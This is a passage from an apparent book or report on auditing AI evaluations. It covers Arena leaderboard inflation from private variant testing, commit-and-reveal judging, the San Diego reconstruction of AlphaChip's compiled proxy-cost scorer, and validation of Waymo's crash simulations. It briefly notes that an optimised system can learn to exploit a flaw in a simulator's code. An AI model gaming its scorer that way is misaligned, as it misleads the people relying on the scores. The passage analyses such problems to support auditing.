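To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, each with a different share of that data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

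| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On a rating scale like Arena's, a rise in win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent equals about 200 points, ten times the inflation from choosing the best of 27 equal variants. It is uncertain how much of this gain would carry over to human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard results correlate at 98.6 percent with Arena's rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena's own prompts. The flat MMLU scores show that the model didn't gain academic knowledge, but a multiple-choice test can't measure whether its answers became more helpful to people outside Arena.

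Publishing every attempt wouldn't remove this advantage. A model that has learned what Arena's users like will keep winning their votes.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these findings. It estimates that private testing inflates scores by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that this inflation disappears as new votes arrive. The accompanying note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that choosing the better of two truly different models is "part of a benchmark's job".

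An outsider can check LMArena's figure of 11 points. Between evenly matched models, one rating point changes the chance of winning by 0.00144. The standard error of a win rate after *n* votes is 0.5/√*n*, so the standard error of the rating is about 347/√*n* points. That is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, and the best of 50 would be 2.25 × 6.3 = 14 points too high. Ties reduce the error somewhat, so LMArena's figure is believable. Such boosts, which LMArena calls "minimal", are larger than some of the leads developers have boasted about.

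LMArena has a stronger case when it criticises the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper's main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points from testing 10. Dividing each gain by *c*(*N*) shows that the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of 27 points in the first case and 65 in the second. Sampling error at normal vote counts is far smaller, so most of such a gain would have to come from real differences between variants, and nobody outside the companies knows how large those are.

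The two sides also give different figures for the share of open models, mostly because they define "open" differently. LMArena objects to a figure of 8.8 percent, which leaves out open-weight models, and puts the share at 40.9 percent. The paper's figures of 29.7 percent for open-weight models and 8.9 percent for fully open-source ones add up to 38.6 percent, which is close to LMArena's number.

In response to the charge of favouritism, LMArena says that its rules on unreleased models have been public since March 2024, that any company may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine. But in the same reply it promises to state explicitly in future that all providers may test several variants. The earlier rules presumably hadn't made this clear, so some companies may not have known they could.

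### Arena's rules and owners in 2026

LMArena revised its policy in May 2025 and has changed it again since. The 2026 column below comes from Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026.

| Subject | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several private variants | Allowed | Allowed |
| Warning label on the score | If the developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel, until 2,000 new votes | For any model tested privately before release, until "enough" new votes |
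| Votes before listing | 3,000, or fewer if the rating is already clear | At least 1,000, typically more |
| Data released | All votes behind the public leaderboard, from July 2025 | "A fraction of the data" |

The warning label now covers more models, and Arena publishes a list of retired ones. A developer that wants a leaderboard score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. But Arena still gives results for unreleased models only to their developers, who can withdraw a model before testing ends. Up to 80 percent of battles may include an unreleased model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, keeps these rules.

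The lower minimum matters because the standard error after 1,000 votes is 11 points, so the top-rated of 27 equally good variants will be rated about 22 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, about 7 points of that inflation remain if Arena keeps the original 1,000 votes, and none if it discards them. The policy doesn't specify which it does, so an auditor should ask for a rating based only on votes cast after release.

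Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *LMArena* that it raised $150 million in January 2026, in a round led by Felicis and the university's investment office. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a second round of $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

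Arena earns its income from AI developers and other businesses that pay for detailed evaluations. This service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). When Arena launched the service, it promised to evaluate all models by the same method "with no preferential treatment". Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* points out that the laboratories paying for private tests also compete on the public leaderboard, which can look like a conflict even if the scoring is sound. Constantin adds that the revenue depends on how much customers use the service, so Arena has a financial reason not to limit the number of private tests, even if it never changes a rating to please a customer.

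### Counting the attempts

A complete run log is the most direct remedy. With all 27 scores, an auditor can compare their spread with what sampling error alone would produce and estimate how much of the best score is luck. If the scores have a standard deviation of 14 points and the standard error is 10, about half of the best score's lead over the average is luck.

It is hard to know whether the log is complete. When an outside organisation runs the test, the auditor should get the log from that organisation, not the developer. When the developer runs its own test, the auditor can compare the log with records kept for other purposes, such as computing bills and job numbers. A gap in the job numbers proves nothing by itself, but the developer should be able to explain it.

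Retesting the published model is a poor substitute for counting the developer's attempts. Suppose each test has a standard error of 10 points and the model scores 20 points lower the second time. That is the average drop when a developer publishes the highest scorer of 27 equally good variants, but a drop at least that large would also occur about 8 percent of the time after a single attempt. A large enough new sample of votes or questions can correct the score, but it still won't show how many attempts the developer made.

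Registration requires a developer to record publicly, before a test, which version it will test, on what, how many times and how it will calculate the score, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. The developer then has to publish the result or explain why it can't. This stops it from quietly dropping a bad result or changing the scoring afterwards. The register has to be public from the start, because a developer could otherwise register 27 tests and mention only one.

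Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants each company may test, for example to three at a time. With a standard error of 10 points, the best score among three equally good variants would still be 8.5 points too high on average, but readers could see all three scores and correct for it. The limit has to apply to a whole product launch, as the paper recommends elsewhere, because a company could otherwise test 27 variants in nine rounds of three.

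Companies may object that publishing scores would reveal products they haven't announced. Arena could publish how many private tests each company ran and the score from each test, without naming or describing the models. That would be enough for the calculation above, but Arena's current policy doesn't provide for it.

### Committing before the result

Commit-and-reveal protocols use cryptography to stop people from changing an answer after they learn something new. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose one for tests in which one AI model grades another:

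1. The judge receives an answer without the name of the model that wrote it, and chooses a score.
2. The judge adds a secret random number, called a salt, and computes a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can work out the original. The salt is necessary because there are few possible scores, and anyone could otherwise hash them all and look for a match.
3. The judge posts the hash on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter.
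4. The model that wrote the answer reveals its identity.
5. The judge publishes the score and the salt. A program on the blockchain hashes them again and accepts the score only if the result matches.

The protocol prevents a judge from adjusting a score after learning whose answer it was. To find out whether judges do this, Pardasani and Singh had seven models grade answers to 58 questions, with and without the authors' names. Three of the seven had written the answers, but none graded its own. The evidence from this pilot is weak. Of the 36 combinations of judge, author and question type in the main tables, three pass the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about two. The abstract highlights a 7-point gap that came from a smaller group of questions, and picking the largest of many gaps inflates it for the same reason as picking the best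 of 27 models.

Even a perfect blockchain record wouldn't limit the number of attempts, because a developer could run 27 variants elsewhere and record only the winner. The record would help if every test had to start on the blockchain, since an abandoned test would leave a hash that nobody ever opened.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes PeerBench, a prototype in which test writers publish hashes of their questions and answers in advance, then later reveal a random part so that others can check it. Models run in a sealed environment that logs and signs everything, and each round replaces some of the questions. This makes it hard to alter a test or falsify a run. But PeerBench's seven principles don't limit how many versions a team may enter, so it would need either such a limit or a rule that every entry appears in the results.

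The sealed exam that Cruz and Aji propose deals with repeated attempts most directly, because each developer commits to one version before seeing the tasks. The types of task also stay secret, so developers can't practise for a particular format. The organisers run all entries with the same software, and decide in advance how often to repeat a run and what to do after a technical failure. A developer may still choose its entry by trying 27 variants on other tests, but luck on those tests won't help in the exam.

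Even on a sealed exam, the winning score tends to be too high. If 20 equally good models each enter once, the winner's score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average, because it is the highest of 20 scores. An auditor should trust the winner's exact score less than the scores of entrants chosen without regard to how they did. Organisers would also have to stop a company from entering several near-identical models under different names.

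### When the owner has already run the test

All of these remedies are harder to apply when the developer owns the test and can run it privately before the official attempt. Suppose the developer tries 27 variants of a model on a fixed set of 400 questions, and each variant would answer half of all such questions correctly. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 percentage points, so the best variant will score about 55 percent, which overstates its accuracy by about 5 points. The overstatement is smaller if the variants tend to get the same questions right. If half of the variance in their sampling errors is shared, it falls to about 3.5 points.

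The developer now registers the winner, commits to that version and runs the test in front of an auditor. If the model gives the same answers as before, it scores 55 percent again. The registration is genuine, the log of the official run is complete, and a commit-and-reveal protocol shows that nobody changed the score. Publishing every official result doesn't help either, because there is only one. Only a log that also covers the private runs would expose the problem, and the developer controls that log.

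New questions would bring the average score back to 50 percent. On Arena, votes cast after release serve the same purpose if the company leaves out the earlier ones. PeerBench and the sealed exam also work if the developer has no access to the new questions. But a developer can't run a sealed exam for itself, and a holdout set it has already used to choose between variants is no longer a valid holdout.

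An auditor of a closed test should therefore have the developer freeze its system before the auditor writes new questions or draws them at random from a pool the developer hasn't used. With a simulator, the auditor can choose new scenarios after the freeze. This removes any advantage the system got from luck on the earlier scenarios, but a system that has learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator's code will do just as well on the new ones.

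## Rebuilding a closed scoring program

New test questions don't help when the fault lies in the scoring code. Owners sometimes release a scoring program in compiled form, which an auditor can run but can't easily read. The auditor can feed it chosen inputs, work out the rule behind its outputs, write an open version and check that the two give the same scores. The auditor can then turn to the more important question of whether a good score leads to a good result in the real world.

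Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego did all of this for AlphaChip, Google's system for laying out parts of computer chips. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they rebuilt the scoring program and tested AlphaChip on public circuits. Google objected to how they ran the tests. The team repeated the work on a larger scale and described developments up to November 2025 in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted that December.

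### How AlphaChip scores a layout

A chip can contain millions of standard cells, which are small units that perform simple logic, and up to several hundred macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. The standard cells then fill the space between them, and wires connect everything. A bad placement makes the wires longer, which slows the chip and increases its power use.

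To judge a placement properly, engineers run design software that places the standard cells, routes every wire, and reports the total wire length, power, area and timing. This takes too long for a program that has to try thousands of placements, so AlphaChip optimises a proxy metric, a faster measure used in place of the outcome that matters. It places macros on a grid one at a time, receives a score after the last one, and gradually learns which choices lead to good scores. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) introduced the system in the *Nature* paper *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* and claimed that in under six hours it produces layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human designers in all key metrics.

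The score is called the proxy cost, and lower is better:

proxy cost = wirelength + *γ* × density + *λ* × congestion.

- Wirelength. A net is a set of connection points, or pins, that a wire has to join. The program draws the smallest rectangle around them and adds its width to its height. For pins at (10, 20), (40, 30) and (25, 60), that gives 30 + 40 = 70. The program averages this over all nets and divides by the width plus the height of the layout area.
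- Density. The program divides the area into grid squares, works out how much of each square the components cover, and averages the fullest 10 percent.
- Congestion. The program estimates how much wiring crosses each square, adds the routing space that macros block, and averages the worst 5 percent.

The weights *γ* and *λ* differ by source. The 2021 paper gives one pair, Google's public code uses another, and Google's engineers recommended a third, which the San Diego team adopted. The choice of pair can change which layout scores better. The table below applies each pair to two layouts of BlackParrot, a public processor design, using the component scores that Cheng and colleagues report.

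| Source of the weights | *γ* | *λ* | AlphaChip's layout | Human expert's layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 paper | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.084 | 0.078 |
| Public code | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.84 |
| Google's engineers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.26 |

The human wins with the 2021 weights, under which wirelength makes up most of the score, and loses with the other two pairs. The first row is a little unfair to AlphaChip, which trained on the third pair and might have found shorter wires if it had trained on the first. Even so, an auditor who recovered the formula but guessed the weights could report the wrong winner.

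### The compiled parts

Google published most of AlphaChip's code in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training, but released two functions only as a compiled program called plc_client. One calculates the proxy cost, and the other places the standard cells before scoring. An earlier step groups these cells into clusters. The placement function starts every cluster in the middle of the chip, then moves the clusters in small steps, pulling connected ones together and pushing overlapping ones apart. The score depends on where the clusters end up, so an auditor has to rebuild both functions.

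*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), Google's reply to its critics, explains that the company compiled these functions for speed, and calls the system fully open-source. But Google trained and tested AlphaChip on circuits from its own AI chips (TPUs), and it has not released those circuits.

### Probing with chosen inputs

An auditor can start with a nearly empty chip, so that only one part of the score changes at a time. Suppose the grid has 10 × 10 squares and the chip holds a single macro that exactly covers some of them. According to TILOS's *Proxy Cost Computation in Circuit Training*, the documentation that the San Diego team published, the density cost would be:

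| Squares covered | Density cost |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 |

The cost stops rising at 10 squares because the program averages only the fullest tenth of the grid. It stops at 0.5 instead of 1 because the program then halves that average. Google had not documented this halving, so anyone who rebuilt the function from the description alone would have doubled every density score. Google's engineers told the team that the halving corrects for the bloated size of the standard-cell clusters.

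A probe has to produce different results under the rules that the auditor considers plausible. For example, the wirelength formula printed in the 2023 study divides by the number of nets, while the documentation divides by their total weight. The two rules agree if every net has weight 1. Suppose instead that one net has weight 3 and length 0.1, and another has weight 1 and length 0.2. The weighted sum is 0.5, so the first rule gives 0.25 and the second gives 0.125. A single run of the compiled program then shows which rule it uses.

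Congestion takes the most work to rebuild because the program uses different routing patterns for different nets. It joins two squares with an L-shaped route that runs along the row of the net's source and then along the column of its destination, so swapping the source and destination moves the bend to the opposite corner. The program uses four other patterns for nets that touch three squares, and it splits larger nets into pairs. The auditor needs test cases for every pattern in every orientation.

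Google's engineers answered Cheng and colleagues' questions from April 2022 onwards, so the team did not have to discover all this by probing. If a program's owner refuses to answer questions, an auditor would need many more probes and could never be sure of having found every special case.

### Checking the copy against the original

The team scored two layouts with both programs. On Google's example circuit, a processor called Ariane, the compiled program gave a congestion cost of 0.984565650 and the open version gave 0.984565675. All six numbers that TILOS lists agree to within one part in ten million, so the differences are probably rounding.

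Two matching layouts are too few to rule out differences on others. If the programs agree on *n* random layouts, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3/*n* of such layouts, so 300 matches would put the rate below about 1 percent. Agreement is also easier to achieve on random layouts. TILOS's *Plc client* states that the open version doesn't handle every corner case, because AlphaChip is unlikely to produce them. A different optimiser might produce them often, especially if they score well. An auditor should therefore also compare the programs on the best layouts from the end of a search.

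The update guards well against errors in its open copy of the scoring program. The team's rival optimiser used the copy to guide its search, but Google's compiled program scored the finished layout. A mistake in the copy could have misdirected the search and made the optimiser look worse, but it could not have improved the optimiser's reported score. This safeguard works only while the owner keeps the compiled program available, and the auditor has to repeat the comparison whenever that program changes, as it did when Google replaced version 0.0.3 with 0.0.4 between the two studies.

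### The first test of AlphaChip

With a working scoring program, the team could run other methods on the same task. The 2023 study used three public designs: Ariane, with 133 macros, BlackParrot, with 220, and MemPool Group, with 324. The team laid out each one in an open 45-nanometre chip technology and a commercial 12-nanometre one. (A smaller number means a newer technology with finer features.)

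The main baseline for AlphaChip was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It starts from a layout, makes random changes such as swapping two macros, keeps those that improve the layout's score, and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. The other baselines were human experts, a commercial placer from the design-software company Cadence, Nvidia's AutoDMP, and RePlAce, an academic program that Cheng and Kahng helped write.

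Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip on 4 of the 6 combinations of design and technology, and on all 17 circuits of an older public collection. Its layouts also used less wire after full routing on 5 of the 6 combinations, though AlphaChip had better total timing on 4. Human experts did better than AlphaChip on the final measurements for BlackParrot and MemPool Group.

An early check suggests that the team was running AlphaChip correctly. Google's engineers trained it in-house on the team's version of Ariane and got similar training curves and final results. Goldie and colleagues reply that the engineers confirmed only that training from scratch worked on one simple case, and that the engineers had raised concerns about the study that the team didn't address.

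### Google's objections and the second test

Goldie and colleagues argue that the 2023 study did not test the method described in *Nature*. The update includes new experiments that address most of their points.

| Google's objection | What the update did | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training on other circuits | Used the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, and also pre-trained its own | Google's training circuits are still private |
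| Too little computing: 26 processes gathering experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16 | Raised the 26 to 256, kept 8 graphics processors, and trained for longer | Still half of what Google used in 2021 |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the training rounds to 400 and repeated failed runs | Identical runs can succeed or fail, and nobody knows exactly why |
| Old technologies, 45 and 12 nanometres | Added Google's own 7-nanometre Ariane and an open academic 7-nanometre technology | No tests on real TPU circuits or on anything newer than 7 nanometres |
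| Rewriting the method may have added errors | Scored every layout with Google's compiled program | Little |

Google's most serious objection was that the 2023 study did not pre-train AlphaChip. AlphaChip's selling point is that it improves with practice, and Goldie and colleagues compare the study to testing a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. By their account, a version without pre-training needed 48 hours on Ariane to approach the results the pre-trained version produced in 6. The 2023 team had followed instructions in Google's repository, according to which training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than those in the paper.

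The new experiments partly support Google. On BlackParrot and MemPool Group, the pre-trained model always scored better than one trained from scratch. The model trained from scratch failed completely on MemPool Group in the 7-nanometre technology. But on Ariane, the pre-trained models took about as long as the others to reach a good layout. When the team pre-trained its own model on MemPool Group, training failed with five or more variants of the circuit.

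Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Google researchers that recommends an 8-processor computing setup. They say that gathering experience faster shortens training but doesn't improve the result. Their best evidence is a direct check on Google's circuit, the 7-nanometre Ariane, for which Google had published a proxy cost. They also made versions with two and four copies of the circuit.

| Circuit | Macros | Google's published result | AlphaChip from scratch | AlphaChip pre-trained | Annealing |
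|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 133 | 0.787 | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.750 |
| Doubled | 266 | None | 0.876 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| Quadrupled | 532 | None | Failed | 0.707 | 0.693 |

The team got a better score from AlphaChip than Google had published, so AlphaChip's results on this circuit are unlikely to be due to too little computing. An auditor who runs someone else's system should always start by at least matching its published score, because otherwise the owner can blame any bad result on the auditor's setup.

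Annealing's lead in this table is small. On another version of Ariane, the team repeated runs of annealing and of AlphaChip trained from scratch. Each method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.010, about the size of the gaps between annealing and the pre-trained model. The repeated runs do show that annealing beats AlphaChip trained from scratch, with an average score of 0.926 against 0.949. The update doesn't report repeated runs for the pre-trained model, the version Google defends.

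Across three designs in three technologies, annealing had the lowest proxy cost of any method in 6 of 9 cases and AlphaChip in the other 3. Annealing also used less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip in 7 of 9. AlphaChip had better total timing in 6 of 9, but timing varies so much between runs that this count means little. On Ariane in the academic 7-nanometre technology, for example, AlphaChip's timing shortfall was 105 nanoseconds and annealing's was 141, but that annealing run was the worst of ten, which averaged 94.

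The difference in computing time and cost is much clearer. For BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre technology, the pre-trained AlphaChip ran for 64 hours, annealing for 11 hours, and Cadence's placer for 20 minutes. At the cloud prices the team quotes, the AlphaChip run comes to about $2,100, excluding pre-training, and the annealing run to about $36.

The 2023 study had reproducibility problems of its own. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the processed circuit files and never got them. According to the update, one step gave different output each time, so nobody can regenerate the exact circuits used in the first study. The 2023 team has since fixed this and published its data and scripts. It has also withdrawn support from one of its criticisms. In 2023 it found that wires were 7 to 10 percent shorter when AlphaChip started from component positions supplied by commercial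 software, a step the *Nature* paper hadn't mentioned. When the team tested the newer version on the same processor, in 7-nanometre instead of 45-nanometre technology, the advantage disappeared.

### Whether the score predicts the finished chip

Even an exact copy of a scoring program can compute a bad metric. To test the metric, an auditor calculates the proxy cost of each layout in a set, runs the same layouts through the full design software, and compares the two rankings.

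Cheng and colleagues did this with Kendall's rank correlation. It is the share of layout pairs that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the proxy orders pairs no better than a coin toss.

| Final measurement | 2023 study, 15 layouts | Update, 30 layouts | Pairs ranked correctly in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
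| Length of wire | 0.257 | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 | 66% |
| Worst timing failure | 0.200 | 0.051 | 53% |
| Total of timing failures | 0.048 | 0.090 | 55% |
| Area of standard cells | −0.010 | 0.058 | 53% |

If there were no real relationship, the standard error of this correlation for *n* layouts would be √(2(2*n* + 5)/(9*n*(*n* − 1))), which is 0.19 for 15 layouts and 0.13 for 30. None of the 2023 correlations is two standard errors from zero, so that study was too small to distinguish a useless proxy from a moderately good one. In the update, the correlations with wire length and power are clearly real. Those with timing are weak at best, as expected, since the proxy's formula doesn't include timing. An auditor needs about 40 layouts to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

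Goldie and colleagues reply that proxies often correlate only weakly with their target, and give the example of language models, which learn by predicting the next word. They also object that the 2023 study excluded every layout with a proxy cost above 0.9 without giving a reason. The update has a similar cut-off, at 1.0. Excluding bad layouts does lower the correlation, just as height predicts basketball success less well among professionals. But the last hours of a search are spent choosing between good layouts, so the narrow range is the right one for judging whether more optimisation is worthwhile. The auditor also needs the wide range to test whether the proxy can reject bad layouts.

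Both correlation studies used only layouts that AlphaChip had made. A harder test is to compare layouts from different methods, as the update's results for BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre technology make possible:

| Layout made by | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total timing shortfall (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 |
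| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | 1,203 |
| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 |
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 |

The layout with the worst proxy cost has the best timing, and the layout with the best proxy cost has the worst timing. For wire length, the proxy ranks only 6 of the 15 possible pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Eight of the nine misranked pairs compare a layout from a method that minimises the proxy (annealing or AlphaChip) with one from a method that doesn't. The proxy correctly orders the three layouts from methods that minimise it. It also ranks 6 of 15 pairs correctly for MemPool Group in the same technology and for BlackParrot in the 12-nanometre one.

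The proxy can help choose between two AlphaChip layouts, but it is a poor way to decide whether AlphaChip beats a human. This also weakens the case for annealing, which won on proxy cost but did not produce a better BlackParrot chip than the human or Cadence did.

### Markov's critique and the inquiry by *Nature*

Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, combined the 2023 study with an unpublished one by other Google researchers and concluded that AlphaChip did not improve on existing methods. He points out that the *Nature* paper reported final measurements for only five TPU circuits and didn't test whether the timing gains could be due to chance. Its comparison with annealing didn't report those measurements and used a weak version of annealing. He also suspects that some test circuits closely resembled the training circuits. Nobody outside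 Google can check this, even with the pre-trained model, because Google didn't release the circuits used to train it.

The unpublished study matters because its authors had access to 20 TPU circuits. Markov reports that in their tests a better version of annealing usually beat AlphaChip in less time. Goldie and colleagues reply that a committee at Google found the study's conclusions unsupported by its experiments, and that they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the annealing results. They add that Markov co-wrote the study and works for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that his article disclosed neither fact. If so, the two studies he combined are less independent of him than readers would have thought. These ties don't affect the San Diego measurements, which anyone with the right software licences can repeat.

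Markov also discusses fraud allegations from a former Google researcher's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny misconduct and cite a court declaration that the researcher told a Google investigator he had no evidence of fraud. An auditor does not need to settle whether there was fraud, since a sincere researcher can also overestimate a system.

*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 and began a second round of peer review. A year later it removed the warning and published the authors' addendum. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor at the journal as writing that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov thinks the addendum resolved none of the main concerns.

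The addendum describes the method in more detail and tests whether the starting positions from commercial software matter. On one TPU circuit, AlphaChip did about as well without them. In a comment on Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, a reader objects that Google chose a single new circuit, one so sparsely filled that even a careless layout might have been good enough. The magazine had asked Google for results on public benchmarks but didn't get any. The inquiry gave outsiders a verdict from people they have reason to trust, but no new data on the five circuits behind the original claim.

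### The evidence from Google's own chips

Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that the company uses it. According to Goldie and colleagues, AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of one TPU generation in 2020, 15 of the next and 25 of the one after, as well as 7 blocks of Google's Axion processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

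Markov suggests that Google may be using its own tool out of loyalty, on blocks where a mediocre layout does no harm. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and its engineers took a long time to trust the layouts. The rising number of blocks favours Google, since chip engineers seem unlikely to accept more of these layouts in each generation if they caused trouble. But the engineers' choice shows only that the layouts were good enough to use, not that annealing, using a fraction of the resources, would have done worse.

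Google compared AlphaChip with commercial software in a blind test in May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer in charge ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, with 3 ties. It beat another on 15 and lost on 1, with 4 ties. If the programs were equally good, a result as lopsided as the first would occur about 5 percent of the time, and one as lopsided as the second about once in 2,000 tests. Google withheld the programs' names because their licences forbid publishing comparisons.

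The San Diego team found the opposite, with Cadence's placer producing layouts that used less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip's in all nine comparisons. Goldie and colleagues object that the version of Cadence's placer in the 2023 study came out years after AlphaChip and might have borrowed from it. The San Diego team therefore tried the 2019 version on Ariane in the academic 7-nanometre technology, and its layout still used 13 percent less wire than AlphaChip's.

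Both results could be correct. AlphaChip was trained on TPU circuits and may do better on those than on a processor it wasn't trained on, or Google may have set up the commercial programs less carefully than Cadence's customers would. The two groups tested different circuits, and only Google can run tests on the TPU circuits.

### What the copy can settle

Rebuilding a closed scoring program lets researchers determine what a score means and whether another method can beat it on public circuits. On those circuits, AlphaChip has no clear advantage over annealing and takes far more computing to run. The proxy formula is also now in public use. *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, by naveenvenkat, describes a placement contest that scores entries with it and refers readers to the team's documentation for the exact definitions. Winners of such a contest would still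 need to run their layouts through full design software before claiming a better chip.

A copy of the scoring program cannot show how AlphaChip performs on TPU circuits or how closely its training circuits resembled the ones in the *Nature* paper. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule presents the opposite problem, because outsiders have the rule but not the simulator that scored it.

Google could answer both questions without revealing any circuits. The first would take little computing, because the team's annealing program is public and runs on one server in under 12 hours per circuit. An auditor inside Google could run it on the five circuits from the *Nature* paper, put both sets of layouts through the same design software, and publish the differences in wire, power and timing as percentages. The auditor should repeat each method about ten times, because a single run is such weak evidence about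 timing. For the second question, the auditor would need to compare the 20 training circuits with the five test circuits and report how much they have in common.

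## Testing a closed simulator against real outcomes

Unlike a test set, a simulator computes what happens after the system acts. If a virtual car brakes late, the simulator's equations determine whether it hits a pedestrian. An auditor therefore has to test the simulator separately from the system that scored well in it.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that slows by 5 metres per second every second should stop in 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. A simulator that calculates stopping distances could get this wrong in three ways.

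- The code may not compute what its designers intended. Simulators advance in small time steps. A crude program that moves the car at whatever speed it had when the step began gives 41 metres with steps of a tenth of a second, and 40.1 with steps of a hundredth. Checking for such errors, which engineers call verification, needs no road data.
- The simulator may not match reality even where the owner calibrated it to real measurements. If real cars on the owner's dry test track need 45 metres, the braking figure is wrong.
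- The simulator may match reality on the track but not where the owner uses it. On a wet road the tyres might manage only 4 metres per second every second, and the car would need 50 metres. A simulator calibrated on dry roads would turn some real collisions into near misses.

Validation means comparing a simulator with reality. Owners can easily pass off a good fit to the calibration data as evidence that the simulator is accurate under new conditions, so an auditor should ask whether each comparison used calibration data or new conditions. Google did compare AlphaEvolve's scheduling simulator with live data centres, but outsiders can't see the comparison.

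Optimising a system against a simulator makes the simulator's errors more serious. Suppose the other drivers in a simulator always give way. The error does little harm while the simulated car drives cautiously, but a developer who keeps whichever version finishes its trips fastest will end up with a car that forces its way into traffic. The simulator may be badly wrong about this new car even if it was accurate for the old one.

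### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

The self-driving company Waymo has used simulation in its published safety claims for years. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with a human ready to take over and 65,000 miles without one. Whenever the human took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done alone. The paper lists 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 29 of which happened only in the simulator. Counting these was more candid than ignoring them, but it means that more than half of the listed contacts depend on the simulator being right.

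A year later Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, published *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021). They reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and replaced a human driver with Waymo's software. Some crashes had two drivers to replace, so they ran 91 simulations.

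| Driver that Waymo's software replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three cases with no change, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

The perfect score in the first row is less informative than the result in the second. People start many fatal crashes by speeding, driving drunk or running red lights, and software that obeys the law avoids those. That is a real safety benefit but weak evidence of skill. The second row is a harder test, and Waymo followed it up in 2022 by comparing its software with a model of a sober human who never looks away from the road. The software avoided 75 percent of the crashes and the model human avoided 62.5 percent. Those percentages would fit a set of 16 crashes, of which the software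 avoided 12 and the model human 10.

A collection of crashes by human drivers also can't include the kind that only a self-driving car would cause, such as when the car stops suddenly for a shadow and a lorry hits it from behind. An auditor would therefore want a sample of ordinary drives as well.

The results also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. The other vehicles can either follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does (open-loop testing) or react to it (closed-loop testing). If the Waymo car brakes earlier than the human did, a vehicle on a fixed path may hit it when a real driver would have slowed down, or may pass harmlessly when a real driver would have swerved into it. An auditor with access to the simulator could run the 39 responder cases both ways and count how many of the 32 avoided crashes are avoided in both. Outsiders could reconstruct some of the crashes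 from police reports, but they would lack Waymo's driving software.

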